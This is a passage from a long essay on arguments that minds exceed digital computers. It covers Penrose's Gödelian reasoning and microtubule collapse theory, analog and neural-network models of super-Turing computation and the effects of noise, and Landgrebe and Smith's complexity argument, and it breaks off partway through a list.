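A program can approximate Ord's uncomputable number by changing a digit whenever another program stops. Each of its answers about halting is eventually right, which no program can achieve if it is forbidden to retract its answers. Its serious drawback is that there is no general way to tell which of its current answers are final. Mathematicians share this drawback to some extent, since they have occasionally accepted a proof for years before somebody found the gap, as happened with Alfred Kempe's failed proof of the four-colour theorem.

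Replying to nine critics of *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose (1996) maintained that mathematicians' errors do not affect his argument, because they can be corrected and his concern is the ideal standard used to correct them. His argument is about what people can see to be true in principle. He also thinks that scientists who deny that mathematical reasoning is sound are undermining science itself.

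Putnam objected that finding the program of an actual mathematician's brain would be quite different from finding the program of an ideal mathematician. If no program captures our *standards* of correct proof, that "is hardly a problem for physics". Penrose acknowledged that it might seem reasonable for a community of computational beings to strive for a noncomputable ideal, but asked how they could recognise the ideal well enough to approach it. The mind-changing program above is one answer, since it approaches a noncomputable set of truths by ordinary computation.

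Tim Maudlin, another of the nine critics, argued that a person produces only a finite amount of speech and writing in a lifetime, and some program could print exactly that. Penrose replied, "be reasonable!" A stored list of answers would have to cover every conversation the person might have had, and the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. Whoever compiled the list would also have to know which mathematical answers were correct. This rules out lists as a serious way to build a machine, but it leaves open whether some compact program could produce equally good answers.

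### Penrose's case against an unknowable program

Penrose draws a more cautious conclusion from Gödel's theorem than Lucas does. He concludes that when mathematicians work out what is true, they are not following an algorithm they could know to be sound. Chalmers and Putnam both accept something close to this. The dispute is about whether mathematicians might use a sound algorithm that they cannot know to be sound. Penrose considers this possible but far-fetched, and gives three reasons.

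The first argument is that mathematicians do not defer to obscure rules. They can see that their axioms are true and that each step follows, so it would be strange if their ability came from a procedure they could not justify. Chalmers objects that this treats the brain's program as a tidy list of axioms and rules, when a simulation of a whole brain would be nothing like that. A theorem shows that any program that accepts statements can be converted into axioms and rules, but the resulting rules may be as complicated as the brain, and nobody could inspect them and see that they were valid.

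Putnam makes the same objection by supposing that the program that simulates an ideal mathematician is as long as the New York telephone book. Penrose had considered programs simple enough to understand fully and programs too long to write down. Putnam's program falls between the two, because we could print it but could not tell from reading it whether it would output only correct proofs. Every step that a mathematician consciously takes might be clear even though the program that produces those steps is not.

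Penrose's second reason is evolutionary. An algorithm that captured human mathematics would have to deal correctly with questions that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and such questions did not affect our ancestors' survival. He concludes that natural selection must have favoured a general quality of understanding. This is plausible, but it does not show that understanding is noncomputable. A general ability to learn and reason could also be a computation, and one that evolved for hunting or gossip might work for set theory too.

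Finally, Penrose considers a robot mathematician. Even if its finished program were extremely complicated, its makers would know the procedures that produced it, such as training a neural network or imitating natural selection. From those procedures they could in principle construct the formal system that the robot's mathematics amounts to, and the robot could then apply Gödel's theorem to that system. Penrose extends the argument to random inputs and a simulated environment. This is his best answer to Benacerraf, because the program is enormous but the procedures that produced it are short and known. But even complete knowledge of how a program was made would not let its makers deduce that it is sound.

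In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, the logician Solomon Feferman (1995) says he is convinced that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, so his criticism of Penrose is not a defense of mechanical minds. Yet he finds that Penrose's argument does nothing to support that view, and he lists several technical errors in it. For example, Penrose claimed that a consistent system always stays consistent when its Gödel sentence is added. Feferman's counterexample is ordinary arithmetic plus the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. This system is consistent, but adding its own Gödel sentence makes it inconsistent. Penrose accepted the corrections, and Feferman agreed that they did not by themselves undermine the argument.

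Feferman's more important point is that people can learn that a Gödel sentence is true without grasping, all at once, that everything in the system is true. Logicians often show that one system is consistent if another, more trustworthy one is. Mathematicians can therefore have good grounds for trusting their methods without any special faculty of insight. Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture he said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable.

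### The second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a newer argument, which Penrose regards as the central one and which most reviewers missed. It avoids the question of whether we could look at a system and see that it is sound. Instead it supposes that we are the system and derives a contradiction. Let "I am F" mean that F captures every method of mathematical proof that people can in principle use. The argument then goes as follows:

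1. Suppose that I am F. I trust my own methods of proof, so F must be sound.
2. Let F′ be F with the extra assumption "I am F". If I am F, this assumption is true, so F′ is sound as well.
3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just derived that sentence from the assumption that I am F, and F′ contains both my methods and that assumption. So F′ can prove it after all.
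5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whichever system F is.

Chalmers considers this much better than the earlier arguments. If it worked, nobody could discover, even by studying brains, that human reasoning follows a particular program. But he thinks the contradiction comes from the premise that we know we are sound, and has nothing to do with computation. To show this, he drops the assumption that the reasoner is a program and supposes only that it can do arithmetic, knows what it believes, can draw simple inferences and knows that it can, and is certain that it believes no contradictions. We can then construct a sentence S equivalent to "I do not believe S". If the reasoner believed S, it would believe both that it believes S and that it does not, which is a contradiction. Since it is certain that it believes no contradictions, it concludes that it does not believe S. That conclusion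 is equivalent to S, so the reasoner now believes S and has contradicted itself.

Penrose replied that this happens only if the reasoner makes claims about everything. His argument needs only claims of the form "this computation never stops". He describes an imaginary reasoner that believes exactly the true claims of this form. It can safely trust itself because sentence S does not have that form, so the reasoner never has to assert it. Such a reasoner is not a program, since it solves the halting problem.

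The example shows that a noncomputable reasoner could trust itself completely without contradiction, but it doesn't show that people are such reasoners. A computational reasoner that understood Gödel's theorem could not consider its own soundness proved, but could still be very confident of it, which seems to describe human mathematicians fairly well. In 2018 the philosopher Peter Koellner formalised the second argument with explicit axioms for truth and provability, and found that its conclusion did not follow.

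### Objective reduction

Penrose says that physics provides reasons to expect a new law, independent of the argument from Gödel. Quantum mechanics uses two procedures. Between measurements, a system evolves smoothly and predictably, and it can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as being here and being there. When somebody measures the system, they find it in just one of those states, with probabilities that the theory supplies. The theory does not define exactly what counts as a measurement, and Penrose thinks the two procedures are inconsistent.

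His proposal is that superpositions end by themselves, whether or not anybody looks. He calls this objective reduction. In Einstein's theory of gravity, mass curves space and time, so an object in two places at once would produce a superposition of two differently shaped spaces. Penrose suggests that such a state is unstable and lasts for about

τ = ħ / E_G

where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. For a solid ball of mass m and radius R that is in two places at least its own width apart, E_G is roughly Gm²/R, where G is the gravitational constant.

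A water droplet one micrometre in radius has a mass of about 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, so E_G is about 1.2 × 10⁻³³ joules and the superposition should last about a tenth of a second. Because mass grows with the cube of the radius, the superposition of a droplet ten times wider collapses 100,000 times sooner.

| Object in two places at once | Approximate time to collapse |
|---|---|
| Proton | 15 million years |
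| Water droplet, radius 0.1 micrometres | 2.5 hours |
| Water droplet, radius 1 micrometre | 0.1 seconds |
| Water droplet, radius 10 micrometres | 1 millionth of a second |

This explains why physicists routinely see superpositions of small particles but nobody sees one of a chair. It also answers the objection that effects combining gravity and quantum mechanics should occur only on scales far removed from those of the brain, such as times of about 10⁻⁴³ seconds, because the very small and very large quantities in the formula largely cancel.

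### Microtubules

The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this might happen in microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape and transport materials. They are made of tubulin, a protein that can take more than one shape. Penrose and Hameroff proposed in the mid-1990s that many tubulins enter a shared superposition of shapes, which lasts until it reaches the threshold for objective reduction. In their account, the superposition then collapses into one pattern of shapes, and this alters the strengths of synapses, the connections between neurons, across thousands of cells at once. Each collapse is supposed to be a moment of conscious experience.

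Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff calculated in 1996 that a quantum superposition of about a billion tubulins, the proteins that make up microtubules, would collapse after half a second. The collapse time is inversely proportional to the superposition's gravitational self-energy, which grows with the number of tubulins. A collapse after 25 milliseconds, which would match a common rhythm of brain activity, would therefore require about 20 billion tubulins.

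The philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland objected in 1995 that colchicine, a gout drug that breaks up microtubules, does not make patients unconscious. Hameroff replied that little of the drug reaches the brain. A harder problem, which Penrose acknowledged in 1996, is how a delicate quantum state could survive inside a microtubule and spread from one neuron to the next.

A superposition is lost when surrounding particles interact with it, a process physicists call decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that in a brain this would take about 10⁻²⁰ seconds for the ions that move when a neuron fires, and about 10⁻¹³ seconds for a microtubule. Neurons take a thousandth of a second or more to act, so on these figures the superposition would be lost too soon to affect them, by a factor of at least ten billion.

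Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model. He had assumed charges displaced by about 24 nanometres, whereas the Penrose-Hameroff proposal involves displacements about the size of an atomic nucleus. With this and other corrections, they calculated a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, and they argued that ordered water and energy supplied by the cell could extend it further.

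Even the upper figure, 10⁻⁴ seconds, is 250 times shorter than 25 milliseconds. The collapse could happen sooner if more tubulins took part, but by Penrose's formula a collapse within that time would need about five trillion of them, and larger superpositions are usually harder to protect. The proposal therefore depends on the extra shielding, which nobody has shown to exist in living neurons.

### Experiments on collapse and on neurons

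Physicists have tested a close relative of Penrose's proposal. In a model that Lajos Diósi developed in the 1980s, gravity-related collapse happens at random and gives particles tiny kicks, which should make charged particles emit faint radiation. Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for this radiation with a germanium detector in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, where about 1,400 metres of rock blocks most cosmic rays. They found no sign of it in two months of data.

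Diósi's model includes a length that measures how spread out the mass of a nucleus is, and the smaller this length, the more radiation there should be. The result, published in 2020, showed that the length must be at least 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about ten times the value expected for nuclei in the crystal, which rules out the simplest version of the model. In 2022 several of the same physicists concluded that a theory of consciousness based on that version was highly implausible.

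The experiment did not refute Penrose's own proposal, which gives a collapse time but does not explain in detail how the collapse happens. Penrose also holds that the collapse need not produce radiation. That makes the proposal harder to test. In 1996, though, he described a modified version of Diósi's model as "extremely close" to his own scheme, so the result should somewhat reduce confidence in Penrose's proposal.

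Other researchers have looked for quantum effects in neurons, often using anaesthetics because they remove consciousness but leave much other brain activity intact. In a 2018 study of mice, forms of xenon whose nuclei have spin, a quantum property, were weaker anaesthetics than forms without it. Mice lost their righting reflex, the ability to turn themselves upright, at about 0.7 atmospheres of the spinless forms and about 1 atmosphere of the others. In 2024 Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules before anaesthetising them with isoflurane. The rats took 69 seconds longer on average to lose the reflex than they did without the drug. In 2023, researchers studying isolated microtubules found that energy from absorbed light travels further along them than expected, about 6.6 nanometres, and that anaesthetics shorten the distance.

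Wiest argued in a 2025 review that results like these support the microtubule theory. They make it more plausible that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia. But microtubules also help transport supplies within neurons, and a drug that affects them could delay unconsciousness through its effect on that transport alone. The xenon result, if it holds up, shows that nuclear spin can affect a chemical process in the brain. The energy transfer lasts only billionths of a second. None of these experiments detected a superposition shared by many tubulins, let alone one ended by gravity. Every effect they reported is compatible with standard quantum mechanics, which a computer can simulate.

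### The missing law

Even if future experiments confirmed both objective reduction and its role in neurons, they would not show that thought is noncomputable. Measurement outcomes are random in standard quantum mechanics, and so is the collapse in Diósi's model. A computer with a source of physical noise could match that kind of behaviour.

Penrose therefore also needs a law that determines, noncomputably, *which* of the superposed states nature selects. He says that this theory "has yet to be discovered" and that his reasons for expecting it to be noncomputable are far from conclusive. He does not think an experiment could detect noncomputability directly. Physicists would first have to find the theory, confirm its other predictions, and then prove mathematically that it is noncomputable, much as they established that Newton's theory is deterministic.

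Penrose's own reasoning also makes the missing physical law very hard to find, because Gödel's argument applies to more than ordinary programs. A machine with an "oracle", a component that correctly answers every halting question about ordinary programs, still cannot answer some questions about machines with oracles. A mathematician who knew that the machine was sound could work out one of those answers. Penrose accepts that the missing law must therefore go beyond oracles of this kind and beyond a whole hierarchy of stronger ones.

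This looks to me like a reason to doubt the argument.

The argument would rule out almost any precisely stated law of nature, computable or not, which suggests that the problem is its requirement that reasoners certify their own soundness.

### What Penrose says about AI

In 1996 Penrose wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could manage the "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue" of the fictional robot in his book. He expected that sensitive enough questioning would eventually expose a machine without genuine understanding. Computers have since become fluent in conversation and have proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

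His recent statements are mostly about consciousness. In an interview released in 2025, he called "artificial intelligence" a misnomer because, in his view, real intelligence requires consciousness. *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, a 2024 conversation that the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI) posted in November 2026, covers his reasons for thinking that consciousness goes beyond computable physics.

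An objection to machine consciousness affects a forecast of general machine capability only if it also implies a limit on what machines can do. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts 14 objections to conscious digital machines by the level at which they apply. It places the objection that consciousness needs a noncomputable ability at the level of inputs and outputs, and the objection that consciousness needs quantum properties at the level of physical construction. If only the quantum objection were correct, a digital machine could do everything a person does without being conscious, and the forecast would not have to change. Penrose holds both views, but his case for a noncomputable ability rests on Gödel's theorem.

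## The view that analog processes give brains powers that digital machines lack

Penrose's argument depends on an undiscovered law of physics, but another argument against digital machines starts from accepted physics. The voltages and chemical concentrations in a brain seem to vary continuously. A continuous quantity has infinitely many digits, and a digital computer can store only finitely many of them, so a brain might do things that no digital computer can. Gandy's theorem does not answer this argument because it does not cover analog machines.

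An analog computer uses continuously varying physical quantities instead of discrete symbols. Engineers relied on such machines until digital ones displaced them in the 1960s. Mathematicians have since worked out what an idealised analog computer can do, which makes the analog argument much easier to test than Penrose's.

### Shannon's general purpose analog computer

In 1931 Vannevar Bush's group at MIT built the differential analyzer, a mechanical device for solving differential equations. Claude Shannon operated it as a student, and in 1941 he described an idealised version, the general purpose analog computer. It has four kinds of unit, joined by wires that carry quantities changing over time:

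- A constant unit outputs a fixed number.
- An adder outputs the sum of its two inputs.
- A multiplier outputs the product of its two inputs.
- An integrator starts from a chosen value and accumulates its input over time.

The wires can form loops, so an integrator's output can help determine its own input.

These units can only produce solutions of polynomial differential equations. Each integrator's input is the rate at which its output changes. Adders and multipliers form that input from constants and integrators' outputs, so it must be a polynomial in those outputs. If the outputs are y₁, …, yₙ, each one therefore satisfies an equation of the form yᵢ′ = pᵢ(y₁, …, yₙ), where pᵢ is a polynomial. Conversely, the units can be wired together to solve any set of such equations.

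Shannon's proof had gaps, as Bournez and Pouly (2018) explain in *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation*. One problem is that some circuits make no sense. For instance, an adder that adds 1 to its own output would need a number x equal to x + 1. Mathematicians took several decades to find a definition that avoids such problems.

Two integrators and a multiplier are enough to generate the sine and cosine functions. The equations are

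y₁′ = y₂ and y₂′ = −y₁,

with y₁ starting at 0 and y₂ at 1. The rate of change of y₁² + y₂² is 2y₁y₂ − 2y₂y₁, which is zero, so y₁² + y₂² always equals 1. The point (y₁, y₂) therefore stays on a circle of radius 1. It moves around the circle at a constant speed of 1, so after time t, y₁ is sin t and y₂ is cos t.

A digital computer has to follow the circle in small steps. The simplest method, with a step of length h, adds h·y₂ to y₁ and subtracts h·y₁ from y₂. Each step follows a straight line, so it ends slightly outside the circle. With h = 0.01, the point is 3.2% too far from the centre after one lap. With h = 0.001, the error is 0.3%, and smaller steps can make it as small as the user likes. Real analog circuits are not exact either. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, a November 2026 review of the field by Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, describes an analog simulation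 of a vibrating string that was off by up to 6% of the string's amplitude within the first period.

### How one weight can hold infinitely many answers

The best-known argument for extra analog power comes from neural networks. In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) studied networks with a fixed number of units that update together in discrete steps. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the network's inputs and the units' previous values, adds a constant, and applies a function σ, which leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, turns lower numbers into 0, and turns higher numbers into 1. What such a network can compute depends on which numbers the designer may use as weights.

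| Weights | What the network can do |
|---|---|
| Whole numbers | The same as a machine with a fixed, finite memory |
| Fractions | The same as a Turing machine |
| Any real numbers, in polynomial time | More than a Turing machine, including some undecidable problems |
| Any real numbers, in exponential time | Answer every yes-or-no question about strings of symbols |

The extra power comes from the digits of the weights. One weight can be a version of Ord's uncomputable number, a base-4 fraction whose nth digit is 2 if program n halts and 0 if it runs forever. If programs 1 and 3 halt and program 2 runs forever, the fraction begins 0.202. Those three digits equal 2/4 + 0/16 + 2/64, or 0.53125.

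A network can read the answers from this fraction, x, one at a time. It computes the answer, d = σ(4x − 1), and then replaces x with 4x − 2d to remove the digit it has just read. For x = 0.53125, 4x − 1 is 1.125, which σ reduces to 1, so the first answer is yes. The new x is 0.125, which gives 0, or no. The next x is 0.5, which gives 1, or yes. Using only the digits 0 and 2 leaves a gap that lets a continuous function like σ distinguish the two digits, since a fraction that starts with 0 is at most 1/6 and one that starts with 2 is at least 1/2.

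If the weight contained the whole infinite fraction, the network could answer any question about halting by reading far enough. Siegelmann and Sontag use the same method in base 9 to store a circuit for every input length, and a network of about 1,000 units can run any such collection of circuits. One such weight is enough, but it has to be noncomputable. The square root of 2 would not work, because a program can compute as many of its digits as the network will use.

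Real-weight networks running in polynomial time can solve exactly the problems in a class called P/poly. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P/poly contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time when given a fairly short hint that depends only on the input's length. Some undecidable problems are in this class. For example, if a row of n ones stands for program n, a one-bit hint for each length is enough to indicate whether the program halts.

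Siegelmann and Sontag defend noncomputable weights by comparing them to physical constants such as the stiffness of a spring or the resistance of a wire. Nobody can measure such a constant exactly, but its true value affects how the system behaves in the long run. They also accept that over any finite time, fractions could replace the constants without changing the system's qualitative behaviour. Brains run for a finite time, so this concession greatly weakens the argument that they have powers digital machines lack.

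### Whether neural signals are analog

In *Neural and Super-Turing Computing*, Siegelmann (2003) applies this model to brains, which encode data in quantities such as a neuron's membrane voltage and firing rate. It is reasonable to call these signals analog, but philosophers who study neural computation have usually meant something weaker by the word than the networks require.

Corey Maley argues that a representation is analog when a physical magnitude increases with the quantity it represents. The magnitude can increase smoothly, like the mercury in a thermometer, or in steps, like a pile of coins that grows with the number of sales. On this account, analog representation doesn't require continuity, let alone infinite precision. Gualtiero Piccinini and Sonya Bahar argued in 2013 that neural computation is a kind of its own, neither digital nor analog. Neurons communicate mostly by spikes,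 brief electrical pulses that either happen or don't, but the spikes' rate or timing, which is usually what matters, varies by degrees.

Both arguments count against calling the brain a digital computer, but the case for simulating brains does not depend on the brain being one. Ulmann and colleagues, including Maley, call biological computation "unquestionably analog" at the physical level. They also point out that networks of chemical reactions with continuously varying concentrations can compute exactly what Turing machines can.

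### Where the noncomputable answers come from

The logician Martin Davis objected that such a network only gives back what somebody put into it. According to *The Power of Analogue-digital Machines*, he argued that a machine can pass the Turing limit only if it receives noncomputable information from outside. In the example above, the weight already contained all the answers about halting before the network started. A Turing machine with the same infinite list on its tape could answer the same questions.

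Siegelmann's later work fits this diagnosis. On the web page *Super-Turing Computation*, Siegelmann describes working with José Balcázar and Ricard Gavaldà to measure how much information a network's weights contain. They found a series of classes between networks with fractions as weights and networks with arbitrary real weights, and the networks' power grew with the information in the weights.

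A randomly chosen resistor almost certainly has a noncomputable resistance, so a defender could reply that nature supplies the information. But the digits of that resistance would not be the answers to anything, so the resistor, like Ord's mineral rod, would be useless as a computer. A brain would benefit only if its synapses had the right digits, and it is hard to see what could have put them there. Natural selection and learning both depend on differences in behaviour. A finite number of ancestors and experiences can fix only finitely many digits, which a program can store. Any further digits would be there by chance and would be no more useful than a source of noise.

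Davis also argued that even if a machine did exceed the Turing limit, nobody could certify that it had. A team led by Younger (2017) built an optical neural network and ran tests intended to verify its super-Turing capability, but tests alone could not do this because any finite record is computable. This objection is weaker than Davis's first. Bournez and Pouly note that finite testing cannot fully verify an ordinary program either, and scientists might still have good theoretical reasons to believe that a device was noncomputable.

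The assumption that physical quantities have infinitely many digits is also doubtful. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (Broersma, Stepney and Wendin, 2017) argues that it confuses a model with the thing modelled. Ecologists often describe animal populations with real numbers, and their equations may give a population of 10.37 foxes, but nobody concludes that the extra digits contain information about foxes. Similarly, physicists' use of real numbers for voltages does not show that a voltage has a meaningful hundredth digit.

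### What noise does to an analog network

Even if the base-4 fraction contained the right digits, the network would have to read them despite noise. Reading just the first 16 answers correctly requires the fraction to be accurate to about one part in ten billion, and each further answer requires four times the accuracy.

The computer scientists Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved a much more general result. It applies to any system that meets four conditions:

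- The system's state is a list of numbers that stay within fixed limits.
- The system works in discrete time steps.
- Noise disturbs the state at every step, and the probability density of where the state ends up is piecewise uniformly continuous (roughly, it has no sudden jumps except at the borders between a limited number of regions).
- For some fixed ρ greater than zero, the system gives the right answer to every input with probability at least ½ + ρ.

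Such a system can recognise only regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. For example, it might check whether a string contains an even number of 1s. It cannot check, for strings of every length, whether there are as many 0s as 1s, because the running difference can grow without limit. This holds for any amount of noise, however small, any running time and any real-valued weights. Noise spreads each state over a range of possible states, and a limited space has room for only finitely many ranges that differ enough to lead to different answers.

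Brains seem to meet these conditions fairly well, since their voltages stay within limits and are noisy. Brains do not work in discrete steps, but Maass and Orponen show how to fit spiking neurons into their framework by dividing time into windows of, say, 30 milliseconds and recording when each neuron fires within a window. Their framework does not cover a person with unlimited paper, because writing on paper adds memory, but a computer can have more memory too.

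The theorem removes the supposed advantage of infinitely precise weights. It does not show that digital machines are better than brains, because it also covers noisy digital computers, and every real laptop has a finite memory. Maass and Sontag showed that networks with Gaussian noise are weaker still. Such networks cannot even recognise the strings that begin with 0, because over a long enough input the noise wipes out any trace of the first symbol.

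### How many bits a noisy signal carries

Shannon also found a formula for how much information a noisy signal can carry. If the signal and the noise are both Gaussian, each independent reading carries at most

½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits,

where S is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. Power is proportional to the square of the voltage.

Suppose that a neuron's voltage typically varies by 5 millivolts around its average because of the signals it receives, and by 0.5 millivolts because of noise. These round numbers are illustrative, not measured. The signal-to-noise ratio (S/N) is then (5/0.5)², or 100, and each reading carries ½ log₂ 101, or about 3.3 bits, enough to distinguish about ten levels. If the noise were ten times smaller, a reading would carry 6.6 bits.

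A digital computer can easily match this precision. An 8-bit number has 256 levels, so over a range of 40 millivolts the levels are 0.16 millivolts apart. Rounding the voltage to the nearest level typically adds an error of about 0.05 millivolts, a tenth of the noise already there. That noise would already cause any part of the brain that depended on finer detail to fail.

Averaging many readings reduces the noise, but if the noise in each reading is independent, each extra bit of accuracy takes four times as many readings. A weight that contains 100 answers about halting must be accurate to at least 100 bits, which would take about 10⁵⁸ readings. At a thousand readings per second, this would take about 10³⁷ times the age of the universe.

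The same kind of estimate works for spikes. Maass and Orponen suggest that a neuron can fire at most about 15 times in 30 milliseconds. If only the number of spikes matters, there are 16 possibilities, or 4 bits. If each spike's timing matters to the nearest millisecond, there are about 600 million possible patterns, or 29 bits. Noise would reduce both figures. Finer timing would raise the second, but the number of bits is finite as long as the precision is limited.

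### Analog and digital computers compute the same functions

Shannon's machine does not need infinitely precise weights, so it is a fairer model of what analog devices can do. It can compute the same functions as a digital computer if both are allowed to take time and improve their answers. It seems weaker only when it has to produce its output in real time and the digital computer does not. Under that restriction, it cannot produce the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the whole ones, although a digital computer can compute it.

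Olivier Bournez, Manuel Campagnolo, Daniel Graça and Emmanuel Hainry proved this in 2007. Take a function f defined on all real numbers from a to b. A Turing machine can compute f if and only if there is a system of polynomial differential equations with these properties:

- The coefficients of the polynomials are fractions.
- One variable starts at the input, x, and all the others start at 0.
- As time passes, the difference between y₁ and f(x) is never more than y₂, and y₂ shrinks towards zero.

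So y₁ approaches the answer, and y₂ bounds the remaining error. The definition of a computable number also requires a known error bound.

One half of the proof is a program that solves the differential equations step by step while tracking the error. The other half builds a Turing machine out of the equations. The symbols on the tape become the digits of a fraction, so moving the head means multiplying or dividing by a fixed number. An oscillating variable acts as a clock that separates one step from the next. Small errors could build up over many steps, so *Turing machines can be efficiently simulated by the General Purpose Analog Computer* (Bournez, Graça and Pouly, 2012) uses functions that pull each value back towards the digit it stands for.

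Polynomial equations can simulate any Turing machine, so the halting problem applies to analog computers too. No general method, analog or digital, can determine whether a given system of these equations will ever reach a given region.

The theorem probably covers standard models of neurons. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for a neuron's voltage, published in 1952, combine exponentials by adding, multiplying and dividing. Shannon's machine can do all of this, and the constants researchers use in the equations are ordinary decimals. If real neurons behave roughly as these equations describe, their continuity gives them no power that a digital computer lacks. A claim that neurons do something the equations leave out would need its own evidence.

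### Whether analog computers are faster

Two machines that compute the same functions may differ greatly in speed. For analog computers, speed is hard even to define, because the mathematics allows any system to run arbitrarily fast. Adding one variable, z, that grows exponentially can make a system do in 10 seconds what originally took about 22,000 seconds. But z also grows to about 22,000 times its starting value, and in a real device z might be a voltage, which would have to increase by that factor.

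Bournez, Graça and Pouly (2018), in *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations*, solved this problem by measuring the length of the path the variables trace instead of the time taken. In the sine and cosine example, one lap of the circle has length 2π, however fast the point moves. With this measure, analog and digital computers match again. A continuous function on an interval is computable in polynomial time if and only if some system of polynomial equations computes it along a path of polynomial length.

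This theorem again requires the coefficients to be fractions. The endpoints of the interval must be computable in polynomial time, and the path must keep getting longer at some minimum rate so that the system cannot stall. The path's length may grow only polynomially with the size of the input and the number of correct digits wanted. The theorem does not cover devices that exploit quantum effects, because polynomial equations of this kind do not describe those effects.

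An analog computer of Shannon's kind cannot make an intractable problem tractable. It could still be a thousand times faster or cheaper at a particular task, since a constant factor does not change whether a running time is polynomial. The analog argument therefore matters to forecasts only through such constant-factor gains.

### What analog hardware saves

In a review, Ulmann and colleagues report tests comparing REDAC, a programmable analog computer made by the German company anabrid, with an Intel laptop processor. Six of the review's authors work for anabrid, including all three who wrote the section on these tests. The review also describes an analog design for attention, the step in which a language model compares each new word with the earlier ones.

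| Task | Accuracy | Compared with digital hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Three differential equations on REDAC | Errors of up to several percent | 1.7 to 3.6 times faster |
| Simulating a quantum Fourier transform on three qubits, on REDAC | Above 99.9% fidelity | Slower, and uses more energy |
| Attention in a language model | Text comparable to GPT-2's | Up to 10,000 times less energy and 100 times less delay than graphics chips |

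For the three differential equations, the analog computer also appeared to use 1.8 to 3.8 times less energy. This saving is an estimate, because the researchers measured the Intel processor's energy use but calculated REDAC's from the power ratings of its parts.

REDAC's speed advantage grew with the size of the problem. In one simulation of a shock wave in a fluid, it rose from 3.3 times with 8 points to 10.3 times with 32. A digital processor must do more calculations as points are added, whereas an analog computer uses more circuits that all work at once. The drawback is that a problem with a million variables needs about a million integrators.

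One of the equations was the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. REDAC reproduced the rate at which small differences grow, giving 0.909 against an accepted value of 0.906. But after 0.29 seconds its path was unrelated to the one computed digitally, so being analog did not help it track a particular chaotic path.

The attention result is much more impressive, but it applies to only one part of a language model. If attention used 30% of a model's energy, eliminating that energy use entirely would reduce the total by only 30%. GPT-2 is also from 2019 and is far less capable than current models.

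Analog hardware saves the most energy when low precision is good enough. The memory devices in many analog AI chips can reliably hold about 16 levels, or 4 bits. By Shannon's formula, each extra bit of precision requires about four times as much signal power if the noise stays the same. Going from 4 bits to 16 would therefore take about 17 million times the power, while a digital chip would only have to handle numbers four times as long. Engineers can avoid this by splitting a precise number across several 4-bit devices and correcting the result in repeated rounds, but that adds back some of the work that analog hardware was meant to avoid. Converting signals between analog and digital form can also use more energy than the analog computation itself.

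The brain's analog processes are not a reason to expect machines to fall short of people. If those processes explain the brain's low energy use, engineers can build analog hardware too, and more energy-efficient computation would tend to bring general machine capability closer. Estimates of the brain's compute may depend on how efficient its analog processes are.

Analog machines, like brains, have the disadvantage that what they learn is hard to copy. No two analog chips are exactly alike, so a network trained on one chip works less well on another until engineers adjust or retrain it. Some researchers call this "mortal computation", because what the network has learned is lost when its hardware fails. With digital machines, engineers can copy a network's weights perfectly onto any number of them.

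## The view that minds and their surroundings are too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, a biochemist who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that machines will never match human intelligence because nobody can obtain the mathematical models this would take. They made the argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) and repeated it in October 2026. Their claim is compatible with the brain being computable in principle, whereas Penrose and the defenders of analog brains argue that brains do something no program could do.

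Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only by running an algorithm, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Mathematics can model such systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. The most important human abilities, such as holding a conversation and adapting to new situations, need the whole system to work, so a partial model will not reproduce them.
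5. So no computer will ever have these abilities.

In support of the fourth step, Landgrebe and Smith point out that drugs and brain diseases disturb only part of the brain's functioning but can still seriously damage the whole.

The book's standard for a model is that it be "adequate and synoptic". *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) takes its definitions of both terms from the book. A model is synoptic if engineers can use it to build a system or reproduce its behaviour, and adequate if its errors do not matter for the purpose at hand. A map of an underground railway, for example, distorts distances but is adequate for working out where to change trains.

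Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A system can be very complicated without being complex in their sense. They regard a large language model as a logic system despite its billions of parameters.

### Seven features of complex systems

The book lists seven features that make a system complex. As Simon explains them, they are:

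- **Change and evolutionary character.** Parts come and go, and new kinds of part and new kinds of interaction can appear.
- **Element-dependent interactions.** Different parts play different roles, and the roles can change. Two planets attract each other according to their masses and distance, but what two proteins do to each other depends on which proteins they are.
- **Force overlay.** Several of the four basic physical forces act at the same time.
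- **Non-ergodic phase space.** Averages over all the states a system could be in do not reveal the path it will take.
- **Drivenness.** An outside source of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium.
- **Context-dependence.** The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting, and so does the range of states open to it.
- **Chaos.** Small differences in the starting state grow into large ones.

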